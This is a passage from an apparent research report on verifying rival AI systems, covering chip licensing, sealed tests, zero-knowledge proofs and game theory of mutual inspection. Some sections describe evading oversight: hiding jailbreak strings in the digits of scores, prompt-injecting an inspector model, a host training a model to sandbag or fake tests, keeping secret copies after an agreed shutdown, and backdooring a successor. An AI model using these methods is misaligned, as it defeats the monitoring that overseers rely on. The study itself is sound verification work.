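Some proposals would have the chips prevent violations as well as detect them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that work only if they receive a genuine licence. The design repeats the licence-checking circuits many times across the chip, so that an attacker can't bypass the check by disabling one of them. Each request for a licence includes a new random number, which stops the owner from reusing an old licence.

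An inspector could license chips to run only while the host followed the rules. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would slow themselves down unless they regularly received confirmation that the host was complying. This would work even in data centres the inspector had never found, since their chips would also stop being useful.

It would also let whoever issued the licences switch off a rival's AI during a crisis. The issuer could not rewrite the model, but a host would reasonably count a shutdown as a form of subversion. Baker and colleagues recognise this danger and point to proposals that would require several parties to approve any enforcement.

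How well that would protect the host depends on what the parties have to approve. If all of them must agree to renew a licence, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing. If the chips keep working unless several parties agree to a shutdown, a single enemy can't shut them down, but a host with enough allies can break the rules and block the shutdown.

Baker and colleagues also describe a less threatening arrangement in which a few of the host's own chips issue the licences and the inspector monitors all communication with those chips. The inspector could see how many chips the host was using but could not veto a licence. The host would still have to protect the issuing chips, because sabotaging them could stop all the others. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping spares in highly secure places.

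### Building the equipment together

Baker and colleagues list joint development as one possible precaution when neither side trusts the other's equipment. But Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that a participant could plant a backdoor in infrastructure that rivals build together.

They still think research on verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. They reached this view by comparing four areas of AI safety, asking whether working together would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a participant a chance to do harm.

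Rivals have cooperated in this way before. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods, which helped them make progress on arms control. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union. Both countries benefited from avoiding an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. AI monitoring equipment may be harder to share safely if it has to be complex, which is another reason to prefer a current sensor or a splitter to a programmable chip.

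### What engineers had built by late 2026

In late 2026, most of this equipment existed only as designs and small trials. Cankaya and colleagues had tested their gateway only in a software simulation. It handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. They argue that specialised hardware could close the gap, since other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at that speed.

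Researchers have also built software for recording and checking training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that signs hashes of a model, its training data and its settings, but it works only for models trained on tables or images. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model. The company commits to hashes of intermediate results, and the customer can later choose parts of the calculation to repeat inside a protected area of a chip. The customer therefore has to trust the kind of chip security that Baker and colleagues doubt would withstand an attack by a government.

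The hardware trials were small. Kimpson's test covered one chip, which the engineering firm Amodo hosted. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the firm is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring devices on racks of H100s and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Amodo has an interest in promoting the field, and its account gives no results from either project. None of these trials involves two rival governments monitoring each other's working data centres.

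An inspector who examines a copy of the model doesn't need write access to the original. But checking which model the host is running can also create opportunities for sabotage, and methods that reveal more tend to be riskier. A clamp on a power cable can't change anything, but it gives only a rough idea of what the chip is doing. Secure boot could identify the exact weights, but someone has to control the software underneath them. Sabotage through a tap or a licence would probably stop the host's AI rather than change its loyalty, and the host would notice a stoppage sooner than a backdoor. A host that relied on AI for its defence would still have reason to worry, because an enemy planning an attack might want to stop that AI.

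## Can a rival AI be checked without learning how to attack it?

An inspector who works on a copy can't damage the host's live system, but he may still learn how to attack it. Arms negotiators have faced the same problem for a century. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is the main reason countries seldom agree to limit their forces. An inspection that reveals enough to expose cheating may also reveal how to defeat the country being inspected.

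### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states. One could secretly build new weapons. The other can offer it concessions for not doing so, or take some costly action against it, such as war, sanctions or a build-up of its own. If the arming state cheats, its programme succeeds in any given round with probability λ, and then everyone knows about it. If the programme hasn't yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ, which is higher when the arming state allows inspections. The arming state will keep the agreement if:

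δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

*S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. *G* is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than if the other state caught and punished it, and *k* is the cost of trying to build them. The discount factor δ, slightly below one, makes future gains count for less than present ones. The part in brackets is the chance that cheating is discovered, so the left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain. The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which measures how good inspections are.

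There is also an upper limit on how much openness an agreement can require. The more the inspecting state sees, the better it would do in a war, and beyond some point it gains more by using what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state foresees this and refuses to open up that far. An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely reveal enough to expose cheating. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

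The main case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but resisted the inspections that could have confirmed this, because they could also have helped Saddam Hussein's enemies reach him. In captured recordings of their meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he still had weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman believe that Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections if they had not threatened the regime. Nobody can test that, and Iraq did plan to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

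Britain's position between the world wars was closer to that of an AI developer. It opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have shown how few weapons it had in stock, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Inspections might therefore have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A developer that keeps every agreement may also have a weakness to hide, because its model may have flaws that an attacker could use.

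Countries have reached agreements when they could check compliance from outside or find a less revealing way to inspect. Spies could see battleships under construction, and satellites could count missiles in fixed silos. The mobile missiles banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 were harder to count. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't give Soviet inspectors the same access to its own factories. The two sides settled on more limited inspections. American negotiators also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

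Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst for things that are small, quick to produce and similar to civilian goods, and for things kept in the same place as other secrets. AI models look like a hard case by these standards. An inspector needs to examine the same model file that the host needs to protect.

Rivals might not reach an agreement even if this problem were solved. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must first be open to a deal, and that better verification can't make them willing.

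### Devices that answer only yes or no

Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty with warheads. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle some, an inspector will want to know that a sealed container holds a real warhead and not a dummy. Measuring the container's radiation could settle this, but it would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design.

An information barrier deals with this by putting the radiation detector and its computer inside a closed box that shows only a green or a red light. Britain and Norway began developing one together in 2007. Their device measured gamma rays, and a green light meant the container held weapons-grade plutonium. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain couldn't lawfully show it how to make one, so the barrier had to keep the detailed measurements hidden.

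Both sides have to trust the box. The host needs to know that it has no hidden memory or transmitter that could carry the measurements out, and the inspector needs to know that the host hasn't rigged the light to turn green for a dummy warhead. The inspector would also like to take the box apart after the test, but the host can't let the inspector have a device that has measured a real warhead. One answer is to build several identical boxes and choose at random which ones to use and which ones each side may take apart.

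In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that never records the secret. It compares a suspect warhead with one that the inspector already accepts as genuine, for example because he picked it at random from a deployed missile. The test works as follows:

1. The host secretly loads each detector in an array with a starting count. It chooses these counts so that a genuine warhead would bring every detector up to the same total, rather as a photographic negative laid over its print gives an even grey.
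2. The host prepares two such arrays, and the inspector decides at random which one to use with the accepted warhead and which with the suspect one.
3. They fire neutrons through each warhead into its array.
4. The inspector reads the totals. If the suspect warhead is genuine, they are the same everywhere apart from random noise, and he learns nothing about its design.

A host presenting a dummy warhead could load one array to match it, but half the time the inspector would use that array with the genuine warhead and get uneven totals. The host would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten such tests. Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations, and in 2016 researchers demonstrated it with arrangements of metal cubes.

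The warhead test protects an honest host completely, because a genuine warhead produces a blank result. An AI inspection can't guarantee that protection. An inspector can easily check whether two models are identical by comparing their hashes, but nobody has a reference model that is known to be safe, so the inspector has to look for faults instead. Even an honest host's model probably has some, and finding them gives the inspector the information an attacker would want.

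### Sealed tests

The nearest AI equivalent of an information barrier is a sealed test. The host commits to a hash of its model, then loads a copy with that hash onto a small cluster of computers that both sides have checked. The cluster runs the inspector's tests with no outside connection and releases only a report in an agreed format. Afterwards the two sides erase the machines or destroy their storage.

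Scher and Thiergart point out that in a sealed test, the host has to keep its weights secret and the inspector has to keep the questions secret. If the host could read the questions in advance, it could train the model to answer them well.

Building a cluster that both sides trust would be hard, but Confidential Computing might make it unnecessary. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests on chips that support Confidential Computing and putting the signed results in a public registry, so that users can later check that they are talking to a model that passed.

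Confidential computing no longer has to slow a system much. In late 2024, according to Scher and Thiergart, Nvidia's version worked only on a single chip, which is too little for a leading model. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work at Confidential.ai, tested newer B200 chips, including the encrypted traffic between them. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 percent of their throughput, but those with standard software lost 30 to 40 percent. The larger drawback is that both sides have to trust the chip.

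### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, it could show that a model with a given cryptographic commitment scored at least 90 percent on a given test. South, Camuto and colleagues demonstrated such proofs in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) for a range of models with private weights and public test questions.

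The host first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash but is designed to keep the weights secret even after many proofs. It then runs the test and writes the whole calculation as a long list of equations. The proof shows that the equations hold at points the host couldn't predict, so any false step would almost certainly show up. Random numbers mixed into the proof hide the weights.

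These proofs avoid the information barrier's main difficulty, because the two sides don't need to share a device. The host can write the software that produces the proof, and the inspector can write the software that checks it.

Zero-knowledge proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. The same paper offers a much faster protocol, but its proofs include some of the model's weights, which the check is meant to keep secret.

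In November 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, which can work with a model with 400 billion weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that producing the proofs takes about 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

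*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that handles longer texts but does not hide the weights. Solberg estimates that the system would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends it for models whose weights are already public.

| System | Model tested | Time to produce proofs | Size of one proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | Yes |
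| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them used for each token | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip | 18.8 MB | Yes, but not the architecture |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 141 MB | No |

At FlashProve's speed, a test of 10,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take one chip about 26 hours. A government could easily do that. But FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens at once, and by default each proof covers only the next token the model would produce. That is enough for multiple-choice questions, but not for a test in which an AI agent works on a task for hours, where an inspector might expect to see the most dangerous behaviour.

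The proofs also apply to a slightly different model from the one the host uses. Normal models use floating-point arithmetic, which can give slightly different results from run to run, so FlashProve and Sable replace it with whole-number arithmetic. With Sable, the two versions of the 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token 86.3 percent of the time. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) regards this as a basic flaw and proposes checking random samples of the original calculation instead. But at his default settings, a host could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song designed the system to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, so an inspector looking for rare, dangerous behaviour would need much stricter settings, which cost more.

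Proofs about training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs for models of up to 13 billion weights. Proving took about 131 seconds for the largest model on a sample of 512 tokens, while developers train leading models on trillions of tokens.

Some questions are hard to put into a proof because answering them takes judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI-designed drug molecule. To test the molecule independently, a laboratory would need a sample, from which it could work out the secret structure. An inspector has the same difficulty if a person has to read a model's answers to decide whether it was being deceptive. Another AI model could grade the answers inside the proof, but both sides would have to accept its judgement.

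### How much can a short report leak?

A sealed test protects the host only if the report contains no more than it should. An obvious precaution is to keep the report short, and the arithmetic below shows what that would achieve.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Limiting each report to 1,000 bits makes it impractical for an inspector to steal the whole model through reports, because that would take 8 billion of them.

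An attack can be much smaller than a model. Suppose that the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and that some string of 20 tokens makes it misbehave. To write that string down takes:

20 × log₂(100,000) ≈ 332 bits

A 1,000-bit report has room for three of these strings, and the inspector could hide one in ordinary-looking results. If he numbers the tokens from 00000 to 99999, the string becomes a list of 100 digits. In a report that gives 100 scores to three decimal places, he could replace the last digit of each score with a digit from the list, changing each score by less than 0.01.

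The inspector's program could also find the string during the test. The search method described earlier needs 256,000 queries, and a sealed cluster could run them without the host seeing what they were for.

An even shorter report could still tell the inspector which attack works. If he arrives with a numbered list of a million possible attacks, he needs only 20 bits to record which one worked. With a single attack to test, he needs only one bit, and a pass-or-fail light on an information barrier can give him that.

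Information can also leak in ways that limiting the report doesn't prevent. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights. Song points out that an honest host can't produce a proof when the whole-number version of a model disagrees with the version that ran. Whether a proof appears therefore depends on the model's hidden activity, and someone who sends enough queries can learn from the failures.

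A leaked string, like a stolen copy, matters most if outsiders can't query the model and the host hasn't retrained it since the test.

### Secret tests or safe reports

The host can prevent hidden messages if it knows the tests. It runs them on its own copy of the model, works out what the report should contain, and releases the inspector's report only if the two match digit for digit. Both sides must get exactly the same results, so they would have to use whole-number arithmetic or round the scores enough to hide small differences between chips.

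But a host that knows the tests can prepare for them. It could train the model to give reassuring answers to those questions, or to fail the ones that measure dangerous skills. Baker and colleagues warn that even if the questions are secret, a dishonest host might recognise tests sent to its public service by their wording or internet address and fake the results. Secret tests are therefore better than known ones at catching a dishonest host, but they give an honest host less protection.

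Commitments can ease this conflict. The host commits to the hash of its model and the inspector commits to the hash of his tests before either sees what the other has. The cluster runs the tests, and the inspector then shows them to the host, which checks the report before it leaves. By then, neither side can change what it committed to. Zero-knowledge proofs could work in the same order, with the host committing to its weights before it receives the questions.

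In this exchange, the inspector can use each set of tests only once, because the host can train its next model on them. The host also learns from the tests what the inspector knows and fears, and a government might not want to reveal a cyberattack that it had used as a test. The host can still train a model to behave well in anything that looks like a test, and the inspector can still include an attack among the questions and learn openly from the score whether it works. The host could object when it sees that question, but the inspector might reasonably reply that resistance to attack is part of safety.

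A host that doesn't like the result might also refuse to release the report. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The United States wrongly drew that conclusion about Iraq.

Another compromise is for both sides to agree on a large pool of questions and pick the test questions by a joint random draw. Neither side can then choose questions to suit itself, and both can remove any that look like attacks. The host can still train its model on the whole pool. If the pool is broad enough, training the model to behave well on all of it might make it safer in general. But the host could also use the pool to teach the model to hide a dangerous skill, and the scores would look the same.

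Flexible investigation is the hardest to fit into these arrangements. The auditors who found hidden behaviours in the experiments described earlier chose each question after reading the last answer, so they couldn't have listed their questions in advance. A host could approve the investigator's code and repeat the whole investigation afterwards, but only if the investigator is a program.

### Neutral third parties

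A neutral inspector could keep the tests secret from the host and the model's flaws secret from the rival. It would write and run the tests, check that the report contained nothing extra, and tell the rival only whether the host had complied. Coe and Vaynman think that in principle this removes the conflict between transparency and security. In practice, the rival may fear that the inspector would cover up a violation, and the host may fear that the rival has spies on the inspector's staff, as the United States reportedly did in UNSCOM.

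Neutral inspectors have a good record in nuclear non-proliferation. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure by the strongest version of the international inspection system. An earlier version focused on sites that countries had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while under inspection.

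Baker also found that states had accepted considerable exposure. Nearly all of them disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He thinks that if researchers can develop secure, private ways to inspect AI chips, the remaining worries about secrecy will be no worse than those that nuclear treaties overcame. But he was considering rules on large training runs. International inspectors mostly measure nuclear material, and a country can tell its rivals how much uranium it has without showing them how to disable its weapons. Such inspections are more like counting chips than searching a model for hidden goals.

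A third party that searched models for flaws would end up with a record of the flaws it found. METR, for example, has agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a spy who got into METR might learn something about each. The danger would be greater if one body inspected the military systems of several countries. Such a body could assign a separate team to each country and give headquarters only the verdicts, though that would make it harder to notice a team that was biased or had made a mistake.

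Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors who live at the site and have limited contact with their home country. This would slow a leak, but an inspector can memorise a string of 20 tokens and take it home years later. An AI inspector could be easier to contain, because the host could erase it after it delivers its verdict.

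## What changes when the inspectors are themselves AI systems?

An AI inspector is a file, so its owner could let the other side examine it before a visit, run copies of it and delete them afterwards. Nobody can read a human inspector's mind or wipe his memory. If inspector and host are both AI systems, each might read the other's code and predict what it will do. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied programs that read each other's code, and many of their results are encouraging. But most of these results assume that reading a rival's code doesn't help anyone subvert it.

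### Programs that read each other

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players who meet only once will both defect and get 1 each.

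In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game by having each player submit a computer program to make the choice. The programs run on a shared computer and can read each other's text before acting. One program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and he gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. He also proved that in any game, programs like this can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what he could secure if all the others tried to minimize his payoff.

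The rule of cooperating only with an exact copy of oneself is too strict to be practical, because two programs that behave identically would defect against each other if one contained an extra space. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Rival AI developers wouldn't be running the same program anyway.

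Critch, Dennis and Russell studied programs that look at what the other program will do instead of comparing texts (*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, 2022). One of them, DUPOC (defect unless proof of cooperation), searches for a mathematical proof, up to a maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of DUPOC seem to be stuck when they meet, since what each can prove depends on what the other can prove. Critch and colleagues put the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95 percent guessed that both searches would fail.

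Both programs cooperate if the maximum length is large enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs will cooperate. A proof of it would make it true, because each program cooperates when it finds such a proof. Each can confirm this by reading the other's code, so the proof exists and both find it.

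The same logic can also lead both sides to defect. A program called CUPOD (cooperate unless proof of defection) defects only if it can prove that its opponent will. Two copies that can search long enough each prove that the other will defect, so both do, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC. Critch and colleagues see a parallel in institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well. If each would defect once it could confidently predict that the other would, becoming transparent might make both defect. They advise institutions to adopt a policy like DUPOC's before revealing their inner workings. Mutual inspection could therefore lead rival AIs to stop cooperating even if neither found a flaw in the other.

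### Simulating a rival

Running a copy of a program is often easier than proving something about it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can simulate another at a cost. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI manage it. An honest AI would earn $50,000, which she and the company would split. But the company could instruct the AI to take the whole $150,000, so Alice leaves her money in the bank.

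The company then lets Alice spend $7,000 to test the AI in a sandbox before deciding. This creates a new equilibrium in which she runs the test five times out of six and the company cheats only 7 percent of the time. Compared with no deal, she gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap simulation can benefit both players in a broad class of games where the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the player being simulated.

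Another of their examples is closer to inspecting a rival's AI. Two people could start a business and earn 100 each. One of them would protect her share with a four-letter password. Her partner could try to guess it and steal the money, but his chance of success is only one in 456,976 and he would go to jail if he failed, so he doesn't try. If he could cheaply simulate her, he would learn the password. She would foresee this and refuse to go into business with him, leaving both worse off than if simulation were impossible.

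Programs in the prisoner's dilemma can only cooperate or defect, so a program that reads its opponent's code learns what the opponent will do but can't use the code to attack it. A rival with a copy of an AI model's weights, however, can both study the model's behaviour and practise attacks on it. The encouraging results apply to rivals whose code contains nothing useful to an attacker.

### Disclosure with conditions

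*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers a case where disclosure helps an attacker. Two countries are close to war over some territory, and the first offers to divide it. The second country knows whether its own army is strong, but the first doesn't. Inspectors could find out, but they would also learn which of two places is the second country's weak point. A sneak attack is worth the risk only if the attacker knows this, because it would otherwise choose the wrong place half the time. The second country may therefore refuse inspection even if its army is strong, and if the first country is confident enough that its rival is weak, they go to war.

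DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure depend on a commitment. Each side submits a device, such as a program, that determines how the side will act and whether it will reveal its secrets, depending on the other side's device. The second country could reveal its strength and its weak point only to a device that was bound to offer a fair division and leave the weak point alone. If the first country submitted any other device, the second would reveal nothing and respond in whatever way hurt the first country most. They prove that such devices can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could get under that punishment, including peaceful outcomes that simple disclosure couldn't achieve.

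The proof requires each side's device to control what that side does. It also assumes that a side can withhold private information but can't falsify it. In practice, the two sides would need a way to show each other their commitments without exposing their secrets, since a rival that reads the whole program may find both. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for a side's strategy separate from the code that holds its private information. They say neither AI systems nor human institutions could meet these conditions when they wrote, and they present the result as an ideal.

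For rival AIs, control may be the hardest condition to meet. Even if an AI proves that it will never use what it learns about the host's flaws, the company or government that owns it could still read its records and attack the host by other means.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a version that works with programs that aren't exact copies. Each program simulates the other to see whether it discloses and cooperates. Each sometimes cooperates without completing its checks, so that they don't simulate each other forever. A cheating program can exploit this, but if it happens 1 percent of the time, the cheat can gain at most about 2 percent of the game's largest payoff. The design also prevents programs from detecting whether they are in a simulation, because a program that could detect this could cooperate there and defect in the real game. Current language models are fairly good at telling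 tests from real use, which would weaken both this design and Alice's sandbox test.

### How small must the risk be?

Without binding commitments, disclosure is worthwhile only if it is unlikely to reveal a way to attack. The example below illustrates this with invented payoffs.

Two rival AI systems each get a payoff of 1 if neither discloses anything. If both disclose and neither can subvert the other, they cooperate and get 3 each. But after disclosure, each independently finds a way to subvert the other with probability *e*. A system that finds one will use it, because it then gets 5 instead of 3 if the other has found nothing, and −10 instead of −20 if the other has also found one.

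| After both sides disclose | Probability | Payoff to one side |
|---|---|---|
| Neither can subvert the other | (1 − *e*)² | 3 |
| Only this side can | *e*(1 − *e*) | 5 |
| Only the other side can | *e*(1 − *e*) | −20 |
| Both can | *e*² | −10 |

Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results gives each side's expected payoff:

3(1 − *e*)² + 5*e*(1 − *e*) − 20*e*(1 − *e*) − 10*e*² = 3 − 21*e* + 8*e*²

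This exceeds 1, the payoff from staying closed, only if *e* is below about 10 percent. At 5 percent, disclosure is worth almost 2 to each side, and at 20 percent it is worth about −0.9.

The limit on *e* depends heavily on how bad it is to be subverted. If the lone victim gets −40 instead of −20, *e* has to be below about 5 percent, while at −5 it can be as high as 26 percent. The limit also rises if the systems are already vulnerable from outside. If each has a 5 percent chance of finding a way to subvert the other without any disclosure, staying closed is worth only about 0.17, and disclosure is the better choice as long as each system's total chance of finding a way afterward stays below about 14 percent.

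Nobody has measured *e* for a leading AI model. Attackers given enough time have beaten most published defences for language models more than 90 percent of the time, which would put *e* far above the limit if any successful attack counted. But the example's −20 is meant for something closer to taking control of a model, which is much more serious than getting it to break a rule once. If the rivals could make commitments like those DiGiovanni and Clifton describe, the limit would matter less, because a system that found a flaw couldn't use it.

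### How well do language models fit the theory?

Even with full access to a language model's weights, no one can predict what the model will do in every situation. A program like DUPOC would have to find a proof about the behaviour of billions of weights. The zero-knowledge proofs described earlier don't provide one, because they establish only what a model computed from a particular input, not how it will respond to untried inputs.

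Language models fit the theory better when they write programs to act for them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models could read such programs. They showed the models the code for 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance. The much stronger models released since then would probably score higher.

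Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had AI agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Before writing a new program, each agent could read its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents to deceive their opponents where it helped, including by writing misleading code. Those agents tried feints but didn't score much better than their opponents.

Readable programs of this kind don't reveal what the model that wrote them might do elsewhere. An AI could submit an honest program for a negotiation and then attack its rival in some other way. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast the submitted code, which people can inspect and test, with "opaque neural weights".

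Simulation works better than proof for language models, because the inspector can run the weights without understanding them. But the simulation has to match the conditions in which the rival will use the model. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents tended to cooperate in two games when they had the chance, but cautions that the results depend on the prompt, the context and the exact model. It also cites studies in which agents behaved so inconsistently that their choices looked random. An inspector would therefore need to know the instructions the rival will later give its model, which the rival may not have written yet.

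Separately trained models may also be unable to recognise each other's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that they could unless their developers had coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) likewise argues that requiring agents to reveal their models' source code may be impractical and may lead to incompatible systems.

### An inspector that the host can erase

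One AI could also inspect another and report only a short answer. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a model as a trusted third party between people who don't want to show each other their data. The two sides agree on the model, its instructions and the answers it may give. The model reads the private data, answers and retains nothing. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customer data insecurely, but the business doesn't want to reveal its code. The model reads the code and can answer only yes or no.

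An AI inspector could read a host's weights, training records and internal messages, then report to the rival that sent it whether the host had broken an agreement. It could choose each question based on the last answer, without telling the rival what it had found along the way. The host would then erase the inspector, along with anything it had learned about how to attack the host.

Such an inspector could also make judgements that are hard to put into a cryptographic proof. However, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that its guarantees are weaker than those of a proof. These guarantees depend on the model being capable and trustworthy rather than on mathematical assumptions.

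The inspector also has to run on somebody's computers, and whoever controls them may be able to copy it. If it runs on the host's machines, the host's secrets stay there, but the inspector's weights are exposed to the host. A rival that sent its best AI could be giving the host the weights it was trying to protect. It could send an older or weaker model instead, but that model might miss more. If the inspector runs on the rival's machines, the host has to send its own weights there.

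A host with a copy of the inspector can practise fooling it. The host could search for text that makes the inspector report no violation, then put that text in a training record or a code comment as a prompt injection. Inspection would then give the host the kind of access to the inspector that, according to the argument's second premise, enables subversion.

Secure chips might hide the inspector's weights from the host, but the host has good reason to see them, because an unfamiliar model might have a hidden way to leak the host's secrets. Shumailov and colleagues say secure hardware in effect restricts both sides to models whose weights are known. They also warn that open models let attackers prepare adversarial inputs offline. In January 2025, they found that the secure modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips could not by themselves keep data in memory confidential or ensure that the chips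 retained nothing. Operators would have to isolate the machines and switch them off and on again.

The rival could limit the host's chances to practise against the inspector by keeping it secret until the host had committed to its model and records. But if the host secretly kept a copy, it could use it to practise for the next inspection. This could help even against a new inspector from the same developer, which would probably share some of the old one's flaws. Erasing the inspector mainly protects the host, which controls the machine and can check that the inspector is gone, whereas the rival can't be sure that the host made no copy.

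The rival also can't question an erased inspector about its verdict. If the inspector reported no violation, there might have been none, or the host might have fooled it. The AI analysts that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying, even though nobody had designed those agents' records to mislead them. A saved record of the inspector's reasoning would let someone check the verdict, but it would contain the secrets that erasure was supposed to protect.

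DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a more symmetrical arrangement, in which both AIs place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's code and report only what the two sides' commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it. This removes the need for a neutral judge, but both sides have to trust the box, and anyone who broke into it might get copies of both AIs.

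### Building a successor together

Contributors to online forums such as LessWrong, a site for discussing AI and decision-making, have suggested that two AIs that can't verify each other could jointly build another AI. The two AIs would agree on its design and give it goals that are a compromise between their own. They would watch each other build it, then transfer their resources to it and shut down. In a more limited version, each AI builds its own replacement while the other watches. Both proposals are informal arguments, and neither has been tested.

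Kovařík and colleagues point out that simulation can fail if a player supplies fake source code or changes the code after sharing it. Joint construction would address this weakness because an AI that had watched the whole process would know what went into the successor. Neither original AI would have to reveal its own weights, so any flaws in them could stay secret.

But each AI would know the successor's weights and could practise attacking it. That wouldn't matter if both originals really shut down. If one secretly kept a copy of itself, that copy would face an opponent it knew perfectly, and it is very hard to prove that no copy exists. The two AIs would also have to transfer their resources in small steps, or whichever transferred first would be at the other's mercy.

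The successor might not have the agreed goals either. If it were a neural network like today's models, one builder could try to plant a backdoor through the training data. The builders could make this harder by both checking all the data and code and by drawing any random numbers jointly. But developers can't yet reliably establish the goals of the models they train themselves. More advanced AIs might find better methods, or build a successor more like an ordinary program, which they could prove things about. An AI that a company or government controls would also need its owner's consent to be replaced.

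Rivals could instead jointly build only the inspector. Neither would have to send its best model into the other's data centre, and both could check the inspector for backdoors before using it. But both would also have its weights, so a dishonest host could practise fooling it. If the rivals retrained the inspector together just before each visit, on data chosen by a joint random draw, the host would have less time to practise.

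## How could mutual probing lead to conflict, step by step?

The argument's fourth premise is that when a host discovers an intruder, it responds in ways that leave both sides worse off. No public case shows rivals going through the whole cycle over an AI system, so the evidence for this premise comes from game theory and from research on how hacking might affect a crisis.

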